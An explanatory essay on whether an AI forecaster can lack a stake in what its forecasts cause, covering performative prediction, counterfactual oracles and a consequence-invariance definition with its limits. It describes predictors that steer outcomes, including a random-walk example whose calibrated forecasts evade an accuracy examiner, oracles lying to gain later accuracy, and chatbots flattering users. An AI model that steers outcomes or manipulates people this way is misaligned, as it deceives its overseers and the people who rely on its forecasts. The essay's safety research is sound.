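# Disinterested predictors: can an AI forecast the world without a stake in what its forecasts bring about?

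## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor is a system that takes a question and some evidence and returns a probability. Weather services use predictors, and so do lenders who estimate whether a borrower will default. A large language model is also a predictor, since at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Some AI safety researchers hope that an advanced system that only predicts would be safer than one that acts, because a predictor seems to have no reason to steer the world toward a particular outcome.

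When people act on a forecast, it becomes one of the causes of what happens. A predictor whose forecasts influence events could in principle come to make forecasts because of the outcomes they would bring about. We call that disposition a stake, and a predictor without it disinterested.

### How a predictor learns

Most modern predictors are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They give the network an example whose answer they know, measure the error of its output with a formula called the loss, and calculate for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Then they shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with other examples. This procedure doesn't specify how the network must reach a low loss,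 so two networks with the same loss can compute their answers in quite different ways. Much of the argument about predictors with aims depends on this possibility.

One ideal is for such a network to converge to the Bayesian posterior, which is the result of taking a prior, a set of probabilities that someone holds before seeing the data, and updating it on the data by the rules of probability. Suppose one bank in ten is insolvent, and that 60% of insolvent banks publish their accounts late, against 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 banks, six are then insolvent and late, and nine are sound and late, so a bank with late accounts is insolvent with probability 6/15, or 0.4. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the general case as Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ a fixed dataset of n examples. The posterior can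 be badly wrong if the prior is poor or the data thin, and a real network only approximates it. But once someone has settled the prior and the data, these determine the posterior, and nobody's wishes about insolvent banks enter the calculation.

*The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from the AI safety organisation LawZero, describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on the range of actions open to a system, its preferences about how things turn out, and its intelligence. A chess engine has preferences in this sense, since it favours winning over losing. In their view, a classifier that fits its observations in the ordinary way has none, though one whose designers give one class double weight does. So a predictor can be very intelligent and have a great deal of influence without being much of an agent, if it has no preferences about how things turn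 out.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Anyone who wants honest probabilities from a forecaster has to score the forecasts in the right way. One such score, the Brier loss, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. One who exaggerates and reports 0.9 loses only 0.01 if it rains but 0.81 if it doesn't, which raises the average loss to 0.25.

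That holds for every probability. If the true chance is q and the report is p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when p equals q. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it falls from a peak of 0.25 for an even chance to zero for a certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and its negative is the loss developers use to train large language models.

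All of this assumes that the forecaster's choice of p does not affect q. If it does, the forecaster can influence the term q(1 − q).

### When the forecast moves the odds

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread. The forecast leads to drastic public health measures, the disease spreads less, and in hindsight the forecast looks wrong, largely because people acted on it. A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues set up the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts.

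For a single yes-or-no event, let f be the function that takes a released forecast p to the actual probability of the event after people have reacted to the forecast. For tomorrow's rain, f is constant because the forecast doesn't affect the weather, but f varies with p for an election or a share price. A forecast is a fixed point if p = f(p), meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

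The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, answered him. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), both papers used a theorem of the topologist L. E. J. Brouwer to show that a correct public prediction exists whenever the quantities involved stay within bounds and respond to one another continuously.

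When the forecast is a single probability, the proof can be sketched as a graph. The graph shows f as a curve over all forecasts from 0 to 1, along with the diagonal on which the forecast equals the actual probability. Since the actual probability cannot be below 0 or above 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

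The argument fails if the actual probability can jump as the forecast changes. Suppose a regulator rescues a shaky bank whenever the published chance of collapse is at least 0.5, and a rescue cuts the probability of collapse from 0.8 to 0.1. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low and every forecast from 0.5 up is too high, so no forecast is correct. If the regulator instead lends more as the forecast worsens, so that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.7p, the only correct forecast is about 0.47. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point whenever a change in the forecast moves the actual probability by at most some fixed fraction of that change (here 0.7).

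The theoretical existence of a correct forecast is only modestly reassuring. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

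In a more recent and more encouraging result, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomize can efficiently learn, from observed outcomes alone, to issue forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. In the example of the regulator's bank, if the forecaster issues 0.499 four times in seven and 0.5 the other three times, collapses happen half the time, which is within a thousandth of the average forecast. Each number is still wrong on the occasions when the forecaster issues it. The simplest case of Perdomo's theorem guarantees only that the average is right, but he extends the guarantee to larger collections of statistical tests.

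### Two correct forecasts of one bank run

For the question of a stake, having too many fixed points is worse than having none. Take a bank whose depositors all read the same forecast of a run. If the forecast is below 0.5 they mostly leave their money where it is, and the run happens with probability 0.2. If it is 0.5 or more they hurry to withdraw, and the probability is 0.97. A forecast of 0.4 is wrong, because it leads to 0.2, and so is a forecast of 0.6, which leads to 0.97. But 0.2 is correct if released, and so is 0.97. (The jump at 0.5 does no harm this time. Continuity guarantees a fixed point, but a discontinuous f may have some anyway.)

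The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, which means that a fifth of the events it gives a probability of 0.2 should happen, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a thousand separate towns each have such a bank. A forecaster who says 0.2 in every town will see about 200 runs, and one who says 0.97 everywhere will see about 970. Both are perfectly calibrated, but there are about 770 more runs under the second. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them, since the outcomes would keep matching each one's forecasts. Perdomo makes a related criticism of calibration as a goal, constructing a case in which a predictor passes every calibration test but explains none of the variation in outcomes, and has an expected squared error at least as large as that of any predictor in the comparison class.

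The starting forecast may determine whether a forecaster ends up at 0.2 or 0.97. Oesterheld and colleagues have a smoother version of the bank run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose a forecaster there keeps revising its forecast to match the rate of runs that the last one produced. If it starts at 0.65, its forecasts gradually rise to 0.9, and if it starts at 0.55, they fall to 0.1. It stays at 0.6 only if it starts exactly there. The starting point determines the result, so no one chooses among the fixed points. A forecaster that seeks the best expected score, however, does have a reason to pick one fixed point over another.

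Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, sees the real danger in questions that have several self-consistent answers. People consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by its answer, so influence itself is not a fault. But when there are several such answers, "choosing among them is an act", and a capable system could skew its rule for choosing towards outcomes it favours.

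Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the system report the smallest set of probabilities that will still contain the resulting probability, whichever part of the set the reader adopts. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced, and her chance of success without any answer is 0.4. The smallest set covers the values from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few scattered points up to 0.40, and leaves out both optimistic answers. A more even-handed variant includes all three answers and runs from 0.10 to 0.90. Under either rule the predictor has nothing to select, but the designer still has to choose between the rules, as Heitzig acknowledges. The founder would also learn little from a range as wide as 0.10 to 0.90.

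### Oracles

A machine that only answers questions is called an oracle AI, and Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the idea an early treatment in 2012. Bengio and colleagues characterize that older work as an attempt to get disinterested answers by containing a fully formed superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human. Confinement limits what such a mind can affect directly, but the mind keeps its preferences and can use any answer it gives to act on them.

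In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. It learns only from occasions when nobody does, so its training does not reward it for influencing the outcome. They tested it on the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 100 unobserved, a perfectly trained oracle forecasts 100, but the company earns 130 once the public reads the forecast. A forecast of 175 would have come true. Heitzig objects to the method because a person who reads the answer is no longer in the world that the answer describes.

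Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. They argue that training towards the posterior on a fixed record, without feedback from what the answers cause, gives a predictor no stake in the outcome, and that harmful predictors are rare among those with equally good training scores. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that the scoring itself can cause trouble, because a forecaster that maximizes its expected score on events it can influence may have an incentive to bring about the more predictable ones. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that a capable network develops an internal search for an aim its designers never put into the loss. Aims may also come from the data, since people write to persuade and to get things done, and a predictor that learns from their text learns how they do it. Fornasiere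 and colleagues design against this danger.

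## What it means to have no stake

Someone who asks whether a forecasting system is disinterested could be asking about the formula that scored it in training, how its developers used that formula, the answers it now gives, or the whole product that customers use.

The formula used to score a model during training is called the training objective. If it is the Brier loss on a stored record of past bank failures, it has no term for what people will do with the forecasts. If the developers add a bonus for every bank that survives, the objective favours bank survival.

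Developers can also use a neutral objective in a training process that isn't neutral. Suppose they train twenty networks on the stored record, try each in fifty towns, and keep the network whose towns had the fewest bank runs. All twenty learned from the Brier loss alone, but the developers then chose among them by the consequences of their forecasts. Bengio and colleagues count such choices as part of training, and they also rule out choosing among saved versions of a network by how accurate each was after release.

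Even when training is neutral, the trained predictor may have a bias that nobody rewarded, perhaps left over from the network's random starting weights.

The predictor usually runs inside a larger program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. The scaffold selects which questions to ask and which answers to release. One part of it, the guardrail, withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much. The scaffold is therefore designed to respond to consequences. If two forecasts of the probability of a bank run, 0.2 and 0.97, would each be correct if released, the scaffold may release 0.2 because it leads to fewer runs. The scaffold may also use the predictor to vet proposals from an untrusted AI agent, and the system as a whole then pursues goals even if the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues accept this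 as long as the scaffold's criteria are explicit and audited.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a different rule for choosing between correct forecasts, which is to ignore their consequences and take the one that is least committal about the future. For this bank, both rules would give 0.2. But if the two correct forecasts were 0.03 and 0.5, a scaffold designed to prevent runs would release 0.03, and one that follows the less committal rule would release 0.5.

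### Influence, foresight and harm

LawZero's plain-language summary describes a disinterested system as one with "no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about". This wording implies that the predictions have effects, so a system can influence an outcome without having a stake in it. For example, a central bank's inflation forecast can affect wages across a country even if the forecasting model has no preference about wages. A gambler watching a horse race is in the opposite position, with a large stake in the result but no influence over it.

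A predictor can know what its forecasts will cause and still be disinterested. If it knew nothing about how depositors react, it would forecast bank runs badly. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to forecast other agents' plans and deceptions, and the effects of its own released answers. Someone might ask it, "If the published forecast were 0.6, how likely would a run be?" In the bank example the right answer is 0.97, and the predictor can give it without having a stake in whether a run happens. It would have a stake if it issued a high forecast in order to cause one.

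A disinterested predictor can still do harm. If it publishes a 0.97 probability that a bank will fail, it can start a run that makes the forecast correct. It may also be wrong, since Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and non-strategic, and an honest predictor can still have a poor prior or too little data. Criminals can also use its accurate answers. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument covers only harm that comes from an aim inside the predictor, not misuse or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Fornasiere and colleagues would handle misuse by letting members of the public ask only factual questions, and not what an expert chemist would do in their position.

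### Is wanting to be accurate a stake?

One might object that a predictor trained for accuracy still has accuracy as a goal. A capable enough system could pursue that goal by acquiring more computers or by making the world easier to predict.

Something can be adjusted for accuracy without pursuing accuracy. A manufacturer calibrates a thermometer by moving its markings until the readings match known temperatures, but the thermometer does not try to bring the room to a temperature that it measures well. Whether the same is true of a large neural network trained by gradient descent is disputed, and the fact that developers trained it for accuracy doesn't settle the question.

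If a predictor does care about its accuracy, whether it has a stake in outcomes depends on which events it is scored on. The outcomes in a closed record cannot change, so it can improve its score on them only by forecasting better. If the score also covers events that its forecasts affect, it can do better by changing those events, which gives it a stake in how they turn out. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, but that one that allows for it "may have an incentive to impact the world" by choosing answers that make themselves come true.

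Curiosity would also be a stake, because someone who values knowing the truth has a reason to run experiments, and experiments change things. Fornasiere and colleagues exclude this motive too. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system should average over both and have no drive to find out which is right. Few human scientists would be content with that, and the essay does not recommend it for them.

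### Agency and broken symmetries

Fornasiere and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (its preferences about outcomes) and intelligence. A scale has only one affordance, displaying a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Weakening any one pillar should reduce the danger, since even a highly intelligent, scheming system cannot affect anything if it has no means of acting. LawZero's design aims for high intelligence with few affordances and very little goal-directedness.

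Goal-directedness is the pillar that matters for having a stake. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, an agent with a goal breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal.

But it is not always obvious which treatment of the outcomes is symmetrical. If banks with late accounts are insolvent with probability 0.4, a classifier trained on them with the ordinary logarithmic loss does best by answering 0.4. If its designers count every insolvent bank twice, the best answer rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. Fornasiere and colleagues regard the double weight as a preference the designers added. Yet the best answer would also be 0.57, with no extra weight, if insolvent banks were twice as likely as solvent ones to appear in the training record. We need a baseline to call one of these biased and the other neutral.

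The classifier's bias also need not be a stake in the outcome. The classifier would overstate a bank's risk of insolvency just as much even if no forecast could affect whether the bank failed.

The same relativity applies to language models. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model that only predicts human text is not goal-directed relative to the texts it learned from, although the people who wrote them had many different goals. Developers can easily make the model goal-directed by training it further on instructions or human feedback, or by building a program around it.

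### Shuffling the future

The formal definition uses the prior as its baseline. Bengio and colleagues start from the set of all possible worlds, each of which fully specifies past facts, future events and the forecasts the system will release. The prior assigns a probability to every event, defined as a set of worlds. The past includes the training record and anything that could have caused it, while released forecasts always belong to the future.

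A shuffle, written σ, is a one-to-one rearrangement of these worlds that sends each world to a world with exactly the same past and leaves the prior probability of every event unchanged.

Imagined towns Ashby and Barton have identical banks and histories, and the prior gives neither town a special role. One shuffle swaps their futures, mapping a world with a bank run only in Ashby to the matching world with a run only in Barton. If only Ashby's bank had published its accounts late, this swap would not qualify, because the prior links late accounts with insolvency and the two worlds would no longer be equally probable.

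A shuffle also translates questions. "Will there be a run in Ashby?" becomes "Will there be a run in Barton?" If σy is the translation of a statement y, then a predictor Q is consequence-invariant when translation never changes its answer:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle σ and every pair of questions that Q can take. In the example, Q must give the two towns the same probability of a run.

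Bengio and colleagues extend the idea to training. Let σQ, the shuffled twin of Q, be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers that question's translation. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if it always gives a predictor and its shuffled twin the same score, J(Q) = J(σQ). An objective that penalizes runs in Ashby alone would not meet this condition. A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the corresponding step between their shuffled twins.

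An invariant training process can still produce a predictor that favours one outcome over another. Suppose the random starting weights are as likely to favour a run in Ashby as a run in Barton. An invariant process will preserve that balance, so over many training runs the finished predictors will favour each town equally often, but any one of them may still favour Ashby. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that dangerous biases are rare among imperfectly trained predictors.

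If training actually reached the Bayesian posterior, every such tilt would be gone. The proof takes three steps. Write D for the training record. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

The record concerns only the past, which the shuffle leaves alone, so D is the same event as σD:

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and σD) / P₀(σx and σD).

And a shuffle never changes the prior probability of an event, so we can remove σ throughout:

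Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x).

The proof doesn't require a sensible prior or a representative record. This limits how reassuring the proof is, because the posterior is only as neutral between futures as the prior was.

### A walk that follows its forecasts

A random walk illustrates the definition. A walker starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers, and before each move the predictor forecasts the chance that the next step will be up. The walker then moves up by 1 with probability equal to the forecast, except that the probability can't go below 0.25 or above 0.75. Otherwise it moves down by 1. A forecast of 0.9 is wrong, because the chance is then only 0.75. But every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 makes itself true, so the predictor has a range of correct answers at every move.

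A predictor could use that freedom to steer the walker towards 5. It would forecast 3/4 whenever the walker is below 5, 1/4 whenever it is above, and 1/2 at 5 itself. Below 5, the walker gains half a step per move on average, and it first reaches 5 after an average of ten moves. From then on, it spends about 78% of its time within one step of 5. All the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so an examiner who checked only their accuracy would not detect the steering.

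The definition excludes the predictor that steers towards 5. One of the shuffles exchanges up and down everywhere in the future. Position 3 becomes position −3, and a forecast of 3/4 for a step up becomes a forecast of 3/4 for a step down. The shuffle doesn't move the starting point, and if the prior is even between up and down, it doesn't change the prior's probabilities either. An invariant predictor must therefore give a step up from 3 the same probability as a step down from −3, so its forecasts of a step up from 3 and from −3 must add up to 1. The predictor that steers towards 5 forecasts 3/4 at both places, which adds up to 1.5.

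A predictor that steers the walker towards 0 passes the same test, since it forecasts 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3, as the mirror requires. A predictor that drives the walker towards 5 from anywhere above 0 and towards −5 from anywhere below 0 also passes. The mirror excludes an aim that favours one future over its reflection, and 0 is its own reflection because the walk began there. Similarly, a predictor that tries to keep things as they were could be consequence-invariant.

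Other shuffles might rule out more. If one swapped up and down only at position 3, the forecast there would have to be 1/2, and similar shuffles for every other position would rule out steering entirely. Such a shuffle would have to reverse both the random draw behind the step and the forecast at that position, because the step depends on both. The prior would also have to give the altered pattern of forecasts the same probability as the original, which a prior that favors simple patterns might not do.

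The example also bears on whether a concern for accuracy is a stake. An even forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, while a forecast of 1/4 or 3/4, if it comes true, has one of 0.1875. A predictor that steers the walker towards 0 will therefore score better than one that always forecasts 1/2, and it could steer in order to improve its score while still satisfying the mirror test. An objective that rewarded accuracy on the walker's future steps would also satisfy the test, since a walk and its reflection are equally predictable. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that no objective can be invariant if it rewards predictors for bringing about preferred futures. Their argument, which swaps two outcomes with the same prior probability, works well against a preference for up over down. Whether it rules out a preference for predictable futures in general depends on which finer rearrangements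 of outcomes the prior permits.

### Where the definition gives out

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their definition provides neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even. They intend a broad prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, and they set aside the possibility of someone engineering the prior, or the collection of data, so that the posterior itself steers events. The proof above would still hold if someone did this.

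The definition also doesn't constrain predictions about events that the past already settles. Every shuffle must keep the past fixed, so if past positions and the laws of motion determine the day of an eclipse, no shuffle can change it. A predictor that gave the eclipse a probability of 0.01 would be badly wrong but would not violate the definition. Only training for accuracy can correct such an error.

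Consequence-invariance does not guarantee accuracy, because a predictor that gives every question the same answer is consequence-invariant, whether that answer is 0.5 or 0.97. In the earlier example of the thousand towns, a predictor that always answers 0.97 would cause about 970 bank runs.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a predictor has the property. An examiner who wants to compare a question with its translation must first find a shuffle, and outside toy examples shuffles are complicated. Exchanging a run in Ashby for one in Barton means also exchanging the newspaper reports, the lawsuits and everything else that would follow. The number of possible questions is also vast, and good behaviour on the ones an examiner tries doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Bengio and colleagues call invariance of the training process a strong requirement that is difficult to certify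 from behaviour, and suggest that a weaker version may eventually be needed. They hope to design an objective that is invariant by construction. It is still an open question how exactly the formal property relates to their practical rule, which forbids any training signal based on the consequences of releasing a predictor's answers.

### Incentives and goal-directed behaviour

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines related properties without using shuffles. It uses causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from causes to effects and special symbols for an agent's decision and for the quantity the agent tries to maximize. In the paper's terms, an agent may have an instrumental control incentive over something if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the quantity being maximized. In one example, a system recommends posts to a user. The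 posts change the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks that earn the system its reward, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. If designers instead reward the system for the clicks they would predict from the user's original opinions, that chain disappears.

In the bank example, the forecast influences depositors, their withdrawals cause the run, and the run affects the score. When the score depends only on a closed record, the forecast may still cause a run, but the run cannot affect the score, so the agent has no incentive to influence it. Designers can check for this incentive before training and without specifying a prior. But the method assumes that the agent maximizes the quantity shown in the diagram. It does not detect whether a network has learned a different aim, or whether outcomes affect training through a route the designers forgot to include.

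In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) look at behaviour instead. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, they consider the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then pick the policy that best predicts what the system does. The system's maximum entropy goal-directedness is how much better that policy predicts its choices than uniform guessing does.

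Suppose a forecaster has to choose between the two correct forecasts, 0.2 and 0.97, in each of many towns, and we measure how goal-directed it is towards causing bank runs. If it always releases 0.97, it scores one bit per town, the maximum for a choice between two options. It scores about 0.53 bits if it releases 0.97 nine times in ten, and zero if it releases each forecast half the time. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is zero for any goal that the system's choices cannot affect, so merely forecasting tomorrow's rain does not make a forecaster goal-directed towards it.

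Their experiments used a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid a cliff. When they mixed more random moves into a good policy, its measured goal-directedness fell. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the policy was still optimal, because success is weaker evidence of aiming at a goal when more policies succeed. This suggests that the measure gives sensible results when the experimenters know the goal. But a large predictor is very different from a grid world, and an examiner who doesn't know the goal has to search through candidate goals.

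The predictor that always answers 0.97 shows how much these definitions differ. It is consequence-invariant, and if its developers scored it only on a closed record, the scoring gave it no incentive to control bank runs. Yet it gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards causing them, because that score measures how well an aim would predict the answers, whether or not an aim produced them. An examiner could test for such an aim by changing the towns so that depositors panicked at low forecasts and kept calm at high ones. A predictor with a stake in bank runs would switch to low forecasts once it learned of the change, but this one would keep answering 0.97.

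## The case that training on a fixed record gives no stake

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor would get a stake in the effects of its answers from the way its developers select it. If they keep adjusting a network towards answers that have welcome effects, the finished network will tend to give such answers. Training does not steer the network towards one effect over another if the developers never take the effects into account.

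Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who directs LawZero's research, compares a disinterested predictor to a climate model in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Scientists fit a climate model to physics and past measurements and don't adjust it based on how governments respond to its forecasts, so it gives the same forecast even if people will react to it stupidly. Bengio wants a predictor that likewise has no stake in how people react but can answer questions about almost anything, including people.

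A climate model is an easier case because scientists write most of its equations. The developers of a neural network choose how to train it but do not write the calculations it learns, so LawZero has to secure the network's indifference through training.

### What human feedback rewards

Companies usually train a chatbot first to continue human-written text. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the chatbot's answers, and the developers adjust its weights so that it gives more answers of the kind people preferred. If many of these people like to hear that their savings are safe, the training will favour reassuring answers whether or not their banks are sound. Bengio and colleagues object that this method rewards an answer for its effect on the person judging it, which pushes the chatbot towards steering people instead of informing them. They cite chatbots' tendency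 to flatter users as a present-day example of misalignment.

Rewarding accuracy instead would not solve the problem if the oracle's answers could affect the events it was rewarded for predicting. In the interview, Bengio warns that an oracle trained this way could lie now to be more accurate later. He adds that earlier researchers thought this was the only way to train an oracle. That is too sweeping, since Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle was an exception. Bengio proposes training the network to explain data that already exist.

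### A closed record and a single target

Developers who followed LawZero's design would collect a record of observations and then close it. The record could include past bank runs, and even past forecasts and what followed them, but nothing caused by the new network's own answers. Bengio and colleagues build this in by letting the predictor consider only causal models in which a released answer cannot cause anything in the record. Later observations of the answers' effects can only go into a larger record for another training run. The developers would also rewrite the record to separate what people said from what is true, which is meant to stop the network from imitating the people it learns from.

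The design then requires a training objective, J, with the Bayesian posterior as its only minimum:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large record, so developers can't compare the network's answers with it. Bengio and colleagues instead describe training as the removal of inconsistencies. Suppose a network has learned the figures from the earlier example, that 15 banks in 100 publish their accounts late and 6 of those 15 are insolvent. But it also gives a bank with late accounts a 0.5 probability of insolvency, which would make 7.5 of the 15 insolvent. If the record holds the learned figures in place, an objective that penalizes the discrepancy will push the 0.5 down to 0.4, where the discrepancy disappears, regardless of how depositors would react to the answer.

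J is lowest only at the posterior, which gives one answer to each question. This removes the freedom that caused trouble in the bank run, where forecasts of 0.2 and 0.97 were equally well calibrated.

A real network will stop short of the minimum, which leaves it some freedom. Bengio and colleagues also specify J by what it must achieve, without committing to a formula, but that requirement still settles the target of training. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a network with random weights is very unlikely to have a persistent goal, because pursuing one in a complex world takes many coordinated choices. The remaining danger is that the network picks up a goal during training, as it moves from random weights to the posterior.

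### What developers may not select for

To reduce that danger, Bengio and colleagues ban every training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing the predictor's answers. The ban applies to the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among saved versions of the network. It covers predicted and desired consequences as well as those that have already occurred. For example, developers may not simulate a thousand towns, count the simulated bank runs and penalize the networks whose forecasts caused the most, even though the simulation affects no real depositors. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude objectives that reward a network for its expected future performance. In their design, each update should only make the answer to the current question more accurate, given the data at hand.

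The ban applies even to well-meant selection. A predictor that learned to understate the risk of runs so as to prevent them would have a stake in preventing them. It would also make a poor guardrail, because the scaffold needs an accurate estimate of that risk.

The predictor can still learn about consequences. Suppose developers ask two networks, "If we published a forecast of 0.97, how likely would a bank run be?" One answers 0.97 and the other 0.3. The developers are allowed to favour the first network because its answer is closer to what the evidence supports, but not to favour the second because they expect its low numbers to keep depositors calm.

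Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor could estimate how likely the patch is to repair a flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The predictor can forecast a change in the world, they write, "but causing that change does not increase its training objective". They conclude that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people, conceal information or acquire influence.

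This is a good argument about the incentives that training creates, but a network can still acquire a tendency that nobody selected for. A predictor that models depositors well enough to forecast their behaviour also contains much of the information needed to cause a panic.

### Asking what would follow each release

The design treats questions about the predictor's own answers as a special case, relying on the difference between observing that a forecast came out and making it come out.

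Suppose one bank in ten is insolvent, and a well-informed forecaster publishes a high probability of a run for 90% of the insolvent banks and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 banks, nine insolvent banks and nine sound ones get a high forecast. Someone who sees a high forecast should therefore raise their probability that the bank is insolvent from 0.1 to 0.5, because the forecaster probably had reasons for it. But if a clerk publishes a high forecast for a bank picked at random, the probability that the bank was already insolvent stays at 0.1, even though the forecast can still frighten its depositors.

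In causal theory, the notation for the clerk's case is do(·), which stands for an intervention. Bengio and colleagues write Q for the predictor and Q̃ for the answers the system releases. They require Q to answer questions that contain do(Q̃ = q), meaning "if the system released the answer q". Adding this condition may change Q's predictions about the future, but it must not change Q's estimates about the past.

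During training, developers would ask such questions for many values of q. For the bank whose depositors panic at forecasts of 0.5 or more, the right answer is 0.2 when q is below 0.5 and 0.97 otherwise. Each conditional question has only one right answer, so the predictor never has to choose between the two self-fulfilling answers to the plain question "Will there be a run?" Fornasiere and colleagues take this approach from earlier work on oracles.

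Developers must also prevent training from adjusting the predictor through the effects of its released forecasts. Training may simulate a chain of events, such as a released forecast, the depositors' reaction and a bank run. Gradient descent normally traces the loss back through every step of a calculation to find changes that would reduce it. If it traced the loss back through the released forecast, it could reduce the loss by shifting the predictor toward forecasts that make depositors more predictable.

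Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.3 + 0.6p when the forecast is p, so that the only correct forecast is 0.75. If we include the forecast's effect on depositors, the expected Brier loss is 0.3 − 0.2p², which falls as p rises. Gradient descent would therefore push the forecast past 0.75 to 1, where the probability of a run is 0.9 and the forecast is no longer correct. If the developers block the path through the released forecast, each step of gradient descent is computed with the probability of a run held fixed. The forecast then moves toward that probability and settles at 0.75.

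Blocking that path isn't enough when several forecasts are correct, because the starting weights could still determine which one training reaches. Asking a separate question about each possible release also avoids this problem.

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering these conditional questions accurately is still an open problem. Most of the releases never happen, so the record cannot show what would have followed them. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the record. They also assume that the same causal laws govern the past and the future, so that what the predictor learns from old bank panics will apply to new ones. But old panics may be a weak guide to how people would treat a forecaster they believed to be almost infallible, since there has never been one. The formal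 language that Bengio and colleagues define also does not cover questions containing do(·), which they leave to later work.

A wrong answer to one of these questions matters because the scaffold uses the answers to decide what to release, but it doesn't give the predictor a stake.

### Separating the past from the future

Bengio and colleagues describe one way of writing an objective that obeys the ban on consequences. It has two parts:

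J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past contains the predictor's answers about the record Dₙ, the causes of the events in it, and the causal laws that explain them. Q_future contains its answers about later events, including the effects of its own releases. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to use a number in a calculation but treat it as a constant when working out how to reduce the loss.

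Suppose a model estimates from the record that three in ten depositors withdraw their money at the first bad news. Its forecasts of future bank runs depend on this estimate, and they could be more confident if it were ten in ten. Without the stop-gradient, training on questions about the future might push the estimate up because depositors who all withdraw are easier to predict. The stop-gradient lets the forecasts use the estimate but allows only the record to change it.

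The separation may be less complete in a real network, because the same weights usually produce answers about both the past and the future. An update that improves answers about the future would then also change answers about the past, even with a stop-gradient between them. Bengio and colleagues allow other methods, as long as losses on future questions cannot select beliefs about the past for those beliefs' downstream effects.

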